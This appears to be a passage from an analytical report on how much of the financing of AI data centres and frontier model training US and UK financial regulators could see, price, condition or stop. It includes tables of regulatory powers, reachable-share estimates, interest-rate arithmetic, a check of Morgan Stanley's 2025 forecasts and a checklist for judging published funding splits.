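Regulatory reach covers four separate powers. An authority can see a flow of money if it knows who supplied how much to whom. It can change the price, for example by making a loan more expensive for the bank that grants it. It can attach conditions, so that the recipient gets the money only if it does something in return. And it can stop the flow. Authorities often have only one of these powers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires Amazon to publish its capex every quarter, but it can't tell Amazon to spend less.

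### Which authority can do what

The table reflects current law in the United States, where the five largest frontier developers are based. It leaves out the central bank's power to raise interest rates, which affects every borrower.

| Source | See it | Change its price | Attach conditions | Stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash | SEC, through published accounts | Congress, through tax | no financial authority | no financial authority |
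| Corporate bonds | SEC | insurance supervisors, through the capital insurers hold against them | SEC, on disclosure only | SEC, if the disclosure is misleading |
| Securitised debt | SEC, in less detail if the sale is private | bank and insurance supervisors, through buyers' capital | SEC, mostly on disclosure | SEC, in cases of fraud |
| Bank loans | bank supervisors | bank supervisors, through capital requirements | bank supervisors, on the bank's conduct | bank supervisors, above the limit for one borrower |
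| Private credit | SEC in part; insurance supervisors for insurers' share | bank and insurance supervisors, indirectly | bank and insurance supervisors, indirectly | no one directly |
| Venture equity | SEC, mostly after a stock-market listing | no one directly | foreign-investment screeners, if the investor is foreign | the president, after a screening |
| Sovereign funds | foreign-investment screeners, for stakes they review | no one directly | foreign-investment screeners | the president, after a screening |
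| State funding | the government that pays | the same government | the same government | the same government |

Regulators' most widespread power is to see the funding, but even that has large gaps. Lichtenberg reports that the US Federal Reserve found seven companies had a combined total of about $3 trillion in leases, contracts and guarantees that their balance sheets don't show as debt. To get data on private credit, the Bank of England had to ask firms to provide it voluntarily. Nathanaël Benjamin, one of the Bank's directors, told a parliamentary committee in July that all the major firms had agreed to do so, though many have their headquarters overseas. Randall Kroszner, who sits on the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, called this an important first step but said the data were still incomplete, according to the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026).

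Bank supervisors have the best tools for changing the price of funding. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, told the same hearing that supervisors can raise an individual bank's capital requirements if it concentrates too much risk in one activity. They could do this for AI lending without a new law if they thought the lending endangered the bank.

Regulators' power to stop a loan is much weaker. International rules generally cap a bank's exposure to one borrower at 25% of its core capital, so a bank with $250 billion of core capital could lend Amazon $62.5 billion. ServerNews' *Четыре крупнейших гиперскейлера займут ещё $131 млрд на развитие ИИ-инфраструктуры* (2026) reports that in the autumn Amazon announced an $80 billion credit line, which two such banks could provide in full.

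Foreign-investment screeners can block some kinds of deal outright. CFIUS, the American screening committee, reviews foreign stakes that bring control of a company and, in sensitive technology businesses, smaller stakes that bring a board seat or access to technical information. Small passive shareholdings and ordinary loans generally escape review, so a Gulf fund that buys a hyperscaler's bonds may never be screened.

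Only governments acting as funders hold all four powers. Chip makers that accepted CHIPS Act grants, for example, had to agree to limits on expanding advanced production in China. But American hyperscalers build their data centres with almost no direct state money, so the full set of powers applies only to the smallest flow of funding.

Financial authorities must use their powers for the purposes set by law. The Federal Reserve's May 2026 *Financial Stability Report* ties its work on stability to full employment, stable prices, sound banks and efficient payments. The SEC's main concern is whether investors get honest information. A supervisor could raise the cost of a data centre loan because the tenant might go bankrupt, but it would probably exceed its authority if it considered the loan sound and raised the cost because the tenant might train a dangerous model.

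The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee must reduce risks to the whole UK financial system and, subject to that, support the government's policy on growth. In July, in a passage about Britain's data-centre plans, it said it was looking for obstacles to long-term investment that it could help remove. Its growth objective therefore gives it a reason to support more AI infrastructure.

Financial regulators' mandates overlap with AI safety in one area, cybersecurity. The Bank of England counts frontier models as a risk to financial stability because they can find and exploit flaws in banks' software. A financial authority could plausibly argue that slowing their development protects the banks. So far the Bank has told financial firms to strengthen their defences and patch their systems faster, but it has not tried to limit lending to the developers.

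### The reachable share

The share of funding that regulators could reach depends on which sources count as reachable. In Morgan Stanley's July 2025 forecast, corporate and securitised debt come to $350 billion, or 12% of the $2.9 trillion total. Adding private credit raises the share to 40%, and also adding private equity, venture capital, sovereign funds and other capital raises it to 52%.

All three figures treat each source as either wholly reachable or wholly out of reach. A reachable fraction, r(s), allows for something in between:

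reach = Σₛ share(s) × r(s)

Here share(s) is the share of spending that source s funds, and r(s) is the fraction of that funding over which an authority has a given power. The 12% figure comes from setting r(s) to 1 for corporate and securitised debt and to 0 for everything else.

Private credit needs an intermediate value of r, the share supervisors can reach, because they reach it mainly through the banks and insurers that put money into credit funds. Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) reports that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, put banks' credit lines to private credit at about $220 billion and the whole market at $1.5–2.0 trillion. That makes r about 11–15% through banks alone, and total reach 15–16%. If insurers supplied another 30% of private credit (an assumption, since nobody publishes the figure), total reach would be about 24%. That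 is a much better central estimate of supervisors' reach over lending than 40%, which counts every private loan.

Morgan Stanley's updated forecast, for 2026 to 2028, gives higher shares. It is unclear whether its $3.21 trillion total includes the hyperscalers' operating cash, so the table shows the reachable share both ways. The last column assumes that the total excludes this cash and that including it would add $1.5 trillion.

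| Sources counted as reachable | July 2025 forecast | Update, if the total includes cash | Update, if cash comes on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate and securitised debt | 12% | 31% | 21% |
| Those plus private credit | 40% | 53% | 36% |
| All external finance | 52% | at least 55% | 68% |

The narrowest measure rises on either reading, because the bank now expects hyperscalers and weaker companies to sell far more bonds. The broader measures are less certain. A newer Morgan Stanley forecast, published on the website of its broker E*TRADE, puts capex by the five largest American technology companies at nearly $800 billion in 2026, $1.2 trillion in 2027 and $1.4 trillion in 2028. The total of about $3.4 trillion is more than the update's total for all spenders. If the companies pay for the extra from operating cash, all the shares in the middle column are too high.

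JPMorgan forecasts that the high-grade corporate bond market will supply over $2.1 trillion for data centres over five years, Fortune (2026) reported in June. That is about $420 billion a year, roughly twice the annual average in Morgan Stanley's update.

For frontier training, each source's share already includes the developers' weights, so r(s) is the only factor left to apply. In the table below, r is 1 for every source counted. The 2025 figures use the estimate of who financed the hardware, and the last column uses the scenario in which OpenAI and Anthropic get much of their new hardware from companies that borrow.

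| Funding counted as reachable | 2025 | New hardware (scenario) |
|---|---|---|
| Debt for hardware | 10% | 27% |
| Debt and equity for hardware | 16% | 40% |
| Debt for hardware and buildings combined | 23–31% | 34–42% |

The share of funding that regulators can reach depends heavily on which power they use. If they can see all operating cash, because the companies publish accounts, and 80% of the debt and equity, they can see 97% of the funding for frontier hardware in 2025. If their only power is to change the price of half the debt, they can reach 5% of that funding.

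That debt was also concentrated in two developers. Under the estimate's assumptions, xAI accounts for nearly seven of the ten percentage points and OpenAI for the rest. Google, Meta and Anthropic did 65% of frontier training on hardware that their parents or suppliers bought with cash, so restricting lenders in 2025 would have barely affected them.

### How much a higher price would change

A regulator can oversee a lender and still have little influence over what gets built with the money. Suppose a bank lends $1 billion to a data centre and must fund 13% of the loan, or $130 million, with its shareholders' money. Its supervisor decides that AI loans are risky and doubles the requirement. The bank then replaces another $130 million of borrowing, which costs it 5%, with shareholders' money that has to earn 12%. This adds $9.1 million a year to the bank's costs. If the bank passes all of it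 on, the borrower's interest rate rises by 0.9 percentage points.

Doubling a capital requirement would be a drastic step, but it would impose a slightly smaller penalty than the one Meta voluntarily accepted, by Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate, when it chose a joint venture for Hyperion.

Morgan Stanley's chief fixed-income strategist made the general point in August. The major hyperscalers, whose average credit rating is around AA, are "relatively insensitive to modest changes in borrowing costs", according to Tirupattur (2026), in *Shifts in Credit Markets for the AI Buildout*. They expect to earn more than 25% a year on what they invest. A $10 billion data centre with that return would bring in $2.5 billion a year. If the company borrowed the entire cost, a rise in the interest rate from 5% to 6% would increase its interest bill from $500 million to $600 million and still leave it with $1.9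 billion. (The 25% is a hope, and a company that came to doubt it would care much more about the interest.)

Tirupattur thinks the opposite is true of weaker hyperscalers and data-centre developers, including former bitcoin miners and property trusts. The arithmetic supports him. Take a developer that builds a $1 billion data centre, borrows $750 million at 6.5% and collects rent of 8% of the cost. Ignoring running costs and repayments:

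| Interest rate | Rent | Interest | Left for the owner | Return on the owner's $250 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5% | $80 million | $48.8 million | $31.3 million | 12.5% |
| 7.5% | $80 million | $56.3 million | $23.8 million | 9.5% |
| 8.5% | $80 million | $63.8 million | $16.3 million | 6.5% |

At an 8.5% interest rate, the owner would earn more by lending the $250 million to another developer than by building. A rate increase that a hyperscaler would barely notice could therefore end this project, unless the tenant agreed to pay a higher rent. A hyperscaler that needed capacity quickly might well agree.

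Events in 2026 provided a rough test of this. In April the IMF warned that AI investment could slow significantly if the war in the Middle East persisted, and by mid-July fighting had resumed after a ceasefire. The gap between hyperscalers' bond yields and government bond yields widened over the summer. *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that by October investors wanted higher returns for lending to technology companies.

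In June, Morgan Stanley forecast nearly $570 billion of AI-related debt for 2026, according to Reuters' *Global AI debt issuance to top $500 billion in 2026* (2026). The Federal Reserve, using its own definition, counted over $680 billion by October. Four companies then raised $50 billion and another €15 billion in the week from 29 October, according to Moltzen's *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (2026).

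This is decent evidence that moderately more expensive credit doesn't stop the largest borrowers. It is weaker evidence that credit costs have no effect, because demand for computing power was rising at the same time, and companies might have borrowed even more without the higher costs.

Raising interest rates across the economy is a particularly blunt tool, partly because it would attract some of the lenders that AI borrowers need, even as it made borrowing more expensive. In 2025 Patkar and colleagues named a collapse in yields as one of the main risks to the supply of credit, since insurers and pension funds would have less reason to buy AI debt.

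Guarantees like Nvidia's for OpenAI's campus in Ohio weaken the price effect further, and Tirupattur expects the strongest companies to give more of them. A supervisor that wanted to discourage a loan would struggle to classify it as risky once such a company had promised to cover the rent.

### Where the money would come from instead

A company that loses one source of money can look for another. The fall in construction is roughly

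share of spending funded by the source × cut in that source × fraction that nobody replaces

Suppose regulators reduce all lending by a quarter, and companies replace 60% of the lost money from other sources. If debt funds 40% of data-centre spending, construction falls by 4%. Spending on frontier hardware, where debt's share was 10% in 2025, would fall by 1%, or by 2.7% in the scenario for new hardware. The 60% is an assumption, and the actual share replaced would differ greatly between Alphabet and a former bitcoin miner.

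The easiest replacement for blocked funding is money the companies already have. In the 2025 forecast by Patkar and colleagues, hyperscalers' payments to shareholders and leftover cash came to about six times the value of the bonds they would sell. If regulators had blocked all of those bonds, the companies could still have built the same data centres.

That cushion has since shrunk. JPMorgan expects hyperscalers' capex to rise from $650 billion in 2026 to over $1.1 trillion in 2027, when it expects their operating cash flow to exceed $900 billion, according to Fortune. On those figures, operating cash would no longer cover all of their planned capex, even if they cancelled dividends. But if an authority somehow cut them off from every outside lender and investor, they could still spend $900 billion in 2027, and capex would grow by 38% instead of 69%.

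The true effect would be larger, because the calculation pools the hyperscalers' cash and leaves out the data centres they rent from developers who borrow. Even so, a complete ban on outside money would slow the largest companies' growth without stopping it, and no authority has the power to impose such a ban.

Share sales like Alphabet's are another way around a restriction on lending, and the SEC would have no grounds to block a sale that the company described honestly. Existing shareholders would object more strongly than any regulator, since new shares dilute their stakes. JPMorgan's analysts describe hyperscalers' heavy borrowing as a strategic choice made while conditions were favourable. If that is right, the companies could borrow less when conditions change.

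Foreign lenders also provide a growing part of the money. *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had issued about $229 billion of debt in 2026 by late November, including about $71 billion in foreign currencies. The foreign-currency share was 31% for the four companies together and 44% for Alphabet. In November, 金融界 reported that the asset manager Fidelity International estimated technology companies would issue another €40–60 billion of euro bonds. An American insurance supervisor can't require a German insurer to hold more capital against those bonds.

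European authorities can reach the euro bond market, and the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) has a section on technology companies' growing presence there. Much less funding would escape a restriction that the US, the euro area and the UK adopted together than one adopted by the US alone. But the authorities would have to agree on a purpose, and preventing financial losses is the only one their mandates clearly share.

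Lending can also move to less regulated firms in the same country. In 2013 American supervisors told banks to cut back on loans to heavily indebted companies, and non-bank lenders took over part of the business. If regulators restricted bank lending for AI, borrowers could easily switch to private credit funds, which already compete with banks for data-centre loans. Regulators would then see less of the lending than they did before.

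If a developer can't borrow, a hyperscaler may build the data centre instead. Total computing power might hardly change, but more of it would belong to the few companies rich enough to pay cash.

### Leaders, followers and timing

No prominent central banker or investor has made the full case for using financial regulation to slow frontier AI in any of the work discussed here, but parts of it have supporters. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, argues that financial activity suits AI governance because it is "concentrated, detectable, and excludable". The post addresses a different problem, controlling what AI agents can spend, but data centre funding is also concentrated. JPMorgan arranged both large loans at Abilene, and PIMCO bought nearly two-thirds of Hyperion's debt, so a supervisor could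 learn a lot from a few firms. The private deals are harder to detect, and it would be even harder to exclude a company with as much cash as Amazon.

Brill, who runs investment-grade lending in North America for the asset manager Invesco, makes the strongest claim for credit's influence. He writes that the pace of AI investment depends partly on investors continuing to buy so many new bonds. He expects hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to bottom out at about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive again by 2029. His firm may hold the bonds he discusses, and he says it is keeping cash to buy more as prices fall, so he has a reason to stress how much borrowers need bond investors. But his 2027 figure matches the gap between JPMorgan's forecasts for capex and operating cash that year.

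Brill and Tirupattur disagree less than they seem to. A hyperscaler may not care whether it pays 5% or 6% interest and still need a lender. Capital requirements mostly change the interest rate. A panic among investors could cut off lending, but regulators can't safely start one, and central banks exist partly to prevent panics.

If Brill's timetable is right, outside finance has the most influence over the largest companies in 2027 and 2028, and by 2029 those companies could again pay for everything themselves. Passing a law to give supervisors a new purpose, then writing and enforcing the rules, could easily take until then.

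Lenders already attach conditions to protect their money. Brill reports that they increasingly want faster repayment, finished buildings instead of construction sites, stronger protection in leases and more collateral. A lender could in principle also require the tenant to pass an outside safety audit, and a government could make that a condition of a guarantee or a tax exemption. The borrower would accept only if it couldn't get similar funding without the audit, which is another reason to apply the condition to weak borrowers.

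The argument against using finance as a lever is that those weak borrowers aren't the companies that matter most. According to Tirupattur, higher costs restrain former bitcoin miners and property developers long before they restrain Google. The Bank of England noted that AI companies sold 41% of new US high-yield debt in early 2026, excluding refinancing. Regulators could therefore probably slow that part of the market, but much of the computing power it pays for will serve customers or run smaller models.

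But "follower" describes a borrower's credit rating, and some borrowers with weak ratings supply the leading developers. Oracle, which S&P has downgraded, and SB Energy both supply OpenAI, and Broadcom wants to borrow to pay for Anthropic's chips. Expensive credit would therefore affect two of the three or four most important developers through their suppliers. Google's position would get stronger, because it can train on chips it paid for itself. Making credit expensive would then change who leads the frontier instead of slowing all of it.

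Power may be a tighter constraint than finance. Morgan Stanley projects that American data centres will be short of 38 gigawatts of power between 2026 and 2028, before counting possible remedies. It sees the main obstacle as an accumulation of local decisions that federal policy can't reach, Fortune (2026) reported in August. A county that refuses a grid connection or a building permit stops a project whoever is paying for it. If a power shortage already prevents a tenth of planned data centres from opening, a financial rule that blocks only projects in that tenth has no additional effect.

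Governments can also restrict a particular model directly, without going through the developer's lenders or shareholders. In June 2026 the US government did this by using export controls against Anthropic's Fable model. GlobalCapital's *Europe must bolster capital markets in response to US AI interventions* reports that the controls applied only to foreign nationals, but that Anthropic suspended access for everyone to be sure of complying.

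## Finding the weakest numbers and testing them

Morgan Stanley's July 2025 forecast can now be tested against seventeen months of results. It was far too low on the hyperscalers' capex and borrowing but roughly right about their income. Its private credit figure is still almost impossible to check.

### The forecast against events

Patkar and colleagues expected five hyperscalers to spend almost $1.6 trillion on capex from 2025 to 2028. The companies spent more than $400 billion in 2025, and all but Oracle plan to spend a combined $720–740 billion in 2026. The total for those two years would be at least $1.12 trillion, or 70% of the four-year forecast. At the 2026 rate, they would spend the remaining $480 billion in about eight months.

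Morgan Stanley's newer forecasts for 2026 to 2028 add up to about $3.4 trillion. Adding the $400 billion for 2025 gives $3.8 trillion, 2.4 times the original figure. Other analysts also forecast too little spending. Their consensus forecast for the hyperscalers' 2028 capex was under $600 billion in December 2025, according to the Bank of England, and over $1 trillion by July 2026.

The worldwide total now looks too low as well. Patkar and colleagues put the cost of all the data centres opening in 2026 at $664 billion, and four companies alone plan to spend more than that. Their capex isn't quite comparable, because it includes warehouses and data centres that will open later, but it also excludes spending by every other owner.

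Patkar and colleagues forecast the hyperscalers' operating cash fairly well but badly underestimated their capex. They expected operations to bring in almost $3 trillion over the four years, or roughly $730 billion a year. In 2026 operating cash is running close to capex, at perhaps $700–800 billion, and JPMorgan expects more than $900 billion in 2027. If the old forecast for operating cash and the new one for capex are both right, the hyperscalers will need at least $800 billion from savings, lenders and shareholders by the end of 2028, before paying any dividends. Patkar and colleagues had expected them to borrow $200 billion.

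### Comparing the bond forecasts

Patkar and colleagues describe the $200 billion as "net supply", so it isn't directly comparable with most reported bond sales, which are gross figures.

| Figure | Gross or net | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, July 2025: technology companies' bonds | net | 2025–28 | $200 billion |
| BIS: hyperscalers' bonds | gross | 2025 | over $100 billion |
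| Tianfeng: five cloud companies' bonds | gross | 2026, to 8 October | $229 billion |
| Barclays projection: hyperscalers' investment-grade debt | gross | 2026 | $240 billion |
| Morgan Stanley, June 2026: all AI-related debt | gross | 2026 | nearly $570 billion |

The hyperscalers sold at least $329 billion of bonds between January 2025 and early October 2026. Their net borrowing would be under $200 billion only if they had repaid more than $129 billion in those 21 months. That is very unlikely, because they sold far fewer bonds before 2025 and so had few old ones to repay.

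FactSet's figures let us compare net with net. In the twelve months to mid-2026, the five companies' debt grew by an amount equal to 32% of their capex. Their capex in that period was probably between the $400 billion of 2025 and the $690 billion of their 2026 financial years, so their debt grew by about $130–220 billion. Although that figure includes loans as well as bonds, the companies seem to have borrowed in one year most or all of what they were expected to borrow in four.

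Barclays's projection of $240 billion also went out of date quickly. In July the Bank of England compared it with the $150–170 billion of senior debt that the six largest American banks typically sell in a year. By November the Bank of England's own estimate for hyperscalers was more than $305 billion.

Morgan Stanley's $570 billion covers many more borrowers than the $200 billion does, including developers and chip companies, so the two aren't directly comparable. A fairer comparison is with all the corporate, private and securitised debt in the 2025 forecast, which came to $1.15 trillion over four years. The bank has since forecast about half that amount for a single year, although some of the new debt will replace old debt.

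Even the June forecast looks cautious. Reuters reported that borrowers had raised nearly $236 billion by the end of May, or $47 billion a month. Reaching the forecast's $570 billion required only $48 billion a month for the rest of the year, although Morgan Stanley expected borrowing to speed up. EconoTimes cites a late-November market estimate of $599 billion.

### Why the bond forecast failed

The $200 billion figure was based on the assumption that the companies would be reluctant to borrow. The bank's estimate that three of them could safely borrow $534 billion has turned out to be more useful. Patkar and colleagues did warn that bond sales would be higher if AI revenue grew faster than expected. They also expected borrowing to pick up later in the period, but it did so within months.

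Their assumed limit on how much of any one company's bonds investors will buy also looks wrong. Bloomberg reported in October that Amazon was the world's fourth-largest bond issuer of 2026, after Germany, the European Union and Italy.

On the other hand, the forecast was that credit markets could supply the money without a bottleneck, and so far they have supplied far more than it required. Borrowing has become more expensive, at least for weaker borrowers. Bloomberg reported yields of up to 7.2% on investment-grade bonds for American data-centre projects, and a sharp sell-off in CoreWeave's debt. Yields on some US government bonds reached their highest level since 2002, rather than collapsing as Patkar and colleagues had feared.

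### The line nobody can check

Private credit was the second-largest source in the forecast, at $800 billion. The bank didn't break this down by year, but dividing it in proportion to the bank's yearly spending forecasts gives about $137 billion for 2025. Published counts range from just over $40 billion, by BIS economists, to roughly $130 billion a year, implied by Goldman Sachs's figures. Depending on which count is used, the forecast was either about three times too high or nearly right.

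Morgan Stanley's private credit forecast has barely changed. The same proportional method gives about $660 billion for 2026 to 2028 in the original forecast, compared with $700 billion in the update. The bank did publish yearly figures for securitised debt, and its forecast for those three years rose by half, from $133 billion to $200 billion.

The original method also fails if only one of its inputs is updated. Using $3.8 trillion of hyperscaler capex in the bank's subtraction while leaving the total at $2.9 trillion gives a private credit figure of minus $735 billion. The popular claim that private credit will fund 28% of data centres depends on an outdated capex forecast, and correcting the claim requires a new total.

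### Which inputs move the reachable share

Errors in some inputs affect the result more than errors in others. The test below changes one input at a time and records the change in the share of frontier funding that regulators could reach.

The test starts from the scenario for new hardware, in which OpenAI and Anthropic get much of their equipment from companies that borrow. It then adds the buildings, assuming that landlords own two-thirds of them and borrow 75% of the cost. Under these assumptions, debt pays for 34% of hardware and buildings combined. The test treats all of that debt as reachable and all other money as out of reach.

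| Input | Change | Reachable share |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment of project companies | count landlords' debt and xAI's chip debt as the tenant's money | falls from 34% to 14% |
| Attribution rule | count all of the hyperscalers' net borrowing as spent on capex | rises from 34% to 51% |
| Suppliers of OpenAI's and Anthropic's chips | from the 2025 mix to borrowing companies only | 23–41% |
| Split of outside money between debt and equity | debt share from 63% to 90% | 30–43% |
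| Google's weight | from 19% to 37% of frontier training | 32–36% |
| OpenAI's training share | from 35% to 65% of its compute | 33–36% |

The attribution rule has such a large effect because, in the starting scenario, technology companies' own cash pays for 52% of the combined cost. If 32% of that was really borrowed, as FactSet's figures would imply under the stricter rule, another 17% of the cost counts as debt. (This is slightly too high, because FactSet's group includes Oracle, which the scenario already treats as a borrower.)

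The two inputs at the top of the table are conventions that better data won't settle, so an analyst has to choose them and state the choice. If the aim is to measure regulatory reach, the choice about project companies is fairly easy. A supervisor can act on an insurer that holds Hyperion's debt whether or not Meta's rent repays it, so the debt should be counted under the lender, and the 14% figure doesn't measure regulatory reach. The attribution rule is harder to choose because it depends on what Alphabet or Amazon would have built without the bonds.

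The most important unknown is who will pay for the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use. The debt ratio comes next, because nobody knows whether Abilene's 63% or the 90% at the top of Stargate's plans is more typical. Both inputs could be wrong in the same direction. The reachable share is 20% if both are at their low ends and 52% if both are at their high ends, so the rows of the table understate the full uncertainty.

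Sovereign money has a modest effect on the reachable share. Outside equity pays for about 14% of the combined cost in the starting scenario. If sovereign funds supplied a quarter of that equity and foreign-investment screeners could reach all of that sovereign money, the reachable share would rise by 3.5 percentage points.

The training share affects the percentage least, even though it involved a lot of guesswork. If all five developers' training shares are too high by the same proportion, their weights don't change and neither does the result. Differences between developers change it by only a point or two. The training share has a much larger effect on the amount of money. If frontier training used 12% of the world's working AI chips instead of 23%, the sum within regulators' reach would be about half as large, though the percentage would still be 34%.

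All of these results assume that regulators can reach every borrowed dollar. If they could reach only half, the starting figure would fall to 17%, as large a change as the attribution rule makes. Debate about the reachable share should start with the definition of "reachable" rather than with Google's chip count.

### What the data leave out

The Federal Reserve published its first close look at data-centre financing in its November 2026 stability report. Lichtenberg notes that none of the five previous reports, going back to 2024, had a section on the subject. The new report says private credit deals make the total debt harder to measure. It lists high-yield bond funds, life insurers and business development companies (funds that lend mainly to smaller firms) among the holders of the riskier parts of developers' debt. Barr, the Fed governor, warned that opacity can make a sell-off worse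 because "it is hard to know where risk resides".

The Bank of England thinks even financial firms could struggle to see the full extent of their own exposure to AI companies, because money reaches those companies by many routes, some much less transparent than others. Van Nieuwerburgh makes a similar point about leases, joint ventures and asset-backed loans, which spread the risk among more investors but also make it harder to tell who holds it.

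Banks add to the problem by lending to private credit firms and other non-banks that officials can't see into. Vigna (2026), in *Even the Federal Reserve has trouble seeing into the nonbank black box*, argues that this is a growing concern as such lending increases.

Patkar and colleagues point out that announcements often leave it unclear whether a government will pay for data centres from its budget, through a sovereign fund or by borrowing.

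Several efforts to fill the gaps are under way, most of them concerned with private credit:

- **National accounts.** Stefanescu (2026), in *Introducing Private Credit into the Financial Accounts of the United States*, covers the addition of private credit to the Fed's quarterly tables of who owes what to whom.
- **Balance sheets.** A second Fed note, by Stefanescu (2026), in *U.S. Private Credit Vehicles*, measures the funds themselves. They held about $1.9 trillion of assets at the end of 2025, up from roughly $240 billion in 2012, and private debt funds accounted for $940 billion of that, according to EconoTimes' *US private credit vehicles grow to $1.9 trillion in assets, Fed says* (2026).
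- **A survey of the market.** The Federal Reserve Banks of New York and Dallas planned a pilot survey of American private credit for after the third quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Federal Reserve Readies Pilot Survey to Gauge Private Credit Markets* (2026). The New York Fed has since published answers to frequently asked questions about it.
- **A stress exercise.** The Bank of England is examining how a shock would spread through private markets. It plans an update in early 2027 and a full report in the second quarter, EconoTimes reports.

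These should give analysts a much firmer total for private credit, but won't by themselves show how much of it went to AI. The survey would help most if it separated data-centre borrowers from other borrowers, and loans for buildings from loans for chips.

A better count of private credit won't settle who pays for OpenAI's and Anthropic's chips either. Company disclosures, above all Anthropic's prospectus, have revealed more about this. OpenAI counts for more in the estimate but has published nothing comparable, so a stock-market listing by OpenAI would probably improve estimates of frontier funding more than any of the official projects.

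### A checklist for any published split

1. What does the total include? Look for the years, the countries, power infrastructure and computing unrelated to AI.
2. Who made the original estimate, and when? A capex forecast from 2025 is already out of date, and ten articles quoting Morgan Stanley are one source.
3. Which lines did someone measure, and which are whatever was left over?
4. Are the debt figures gross or net? Do they show a year's borrowing or everything outstanding?
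5. Which attribution rule divides capex between operating cash and borrowing?
6. Where does the debt of a project company like Hyperion's go: under private credit, under bonds or under the tenant?
7. Does any money appear twice, as a construction loan and its refinancing, or as a supplier's investment that returns as rent?
8. Does the split describe all data centres, or the computing that trains frontier models?
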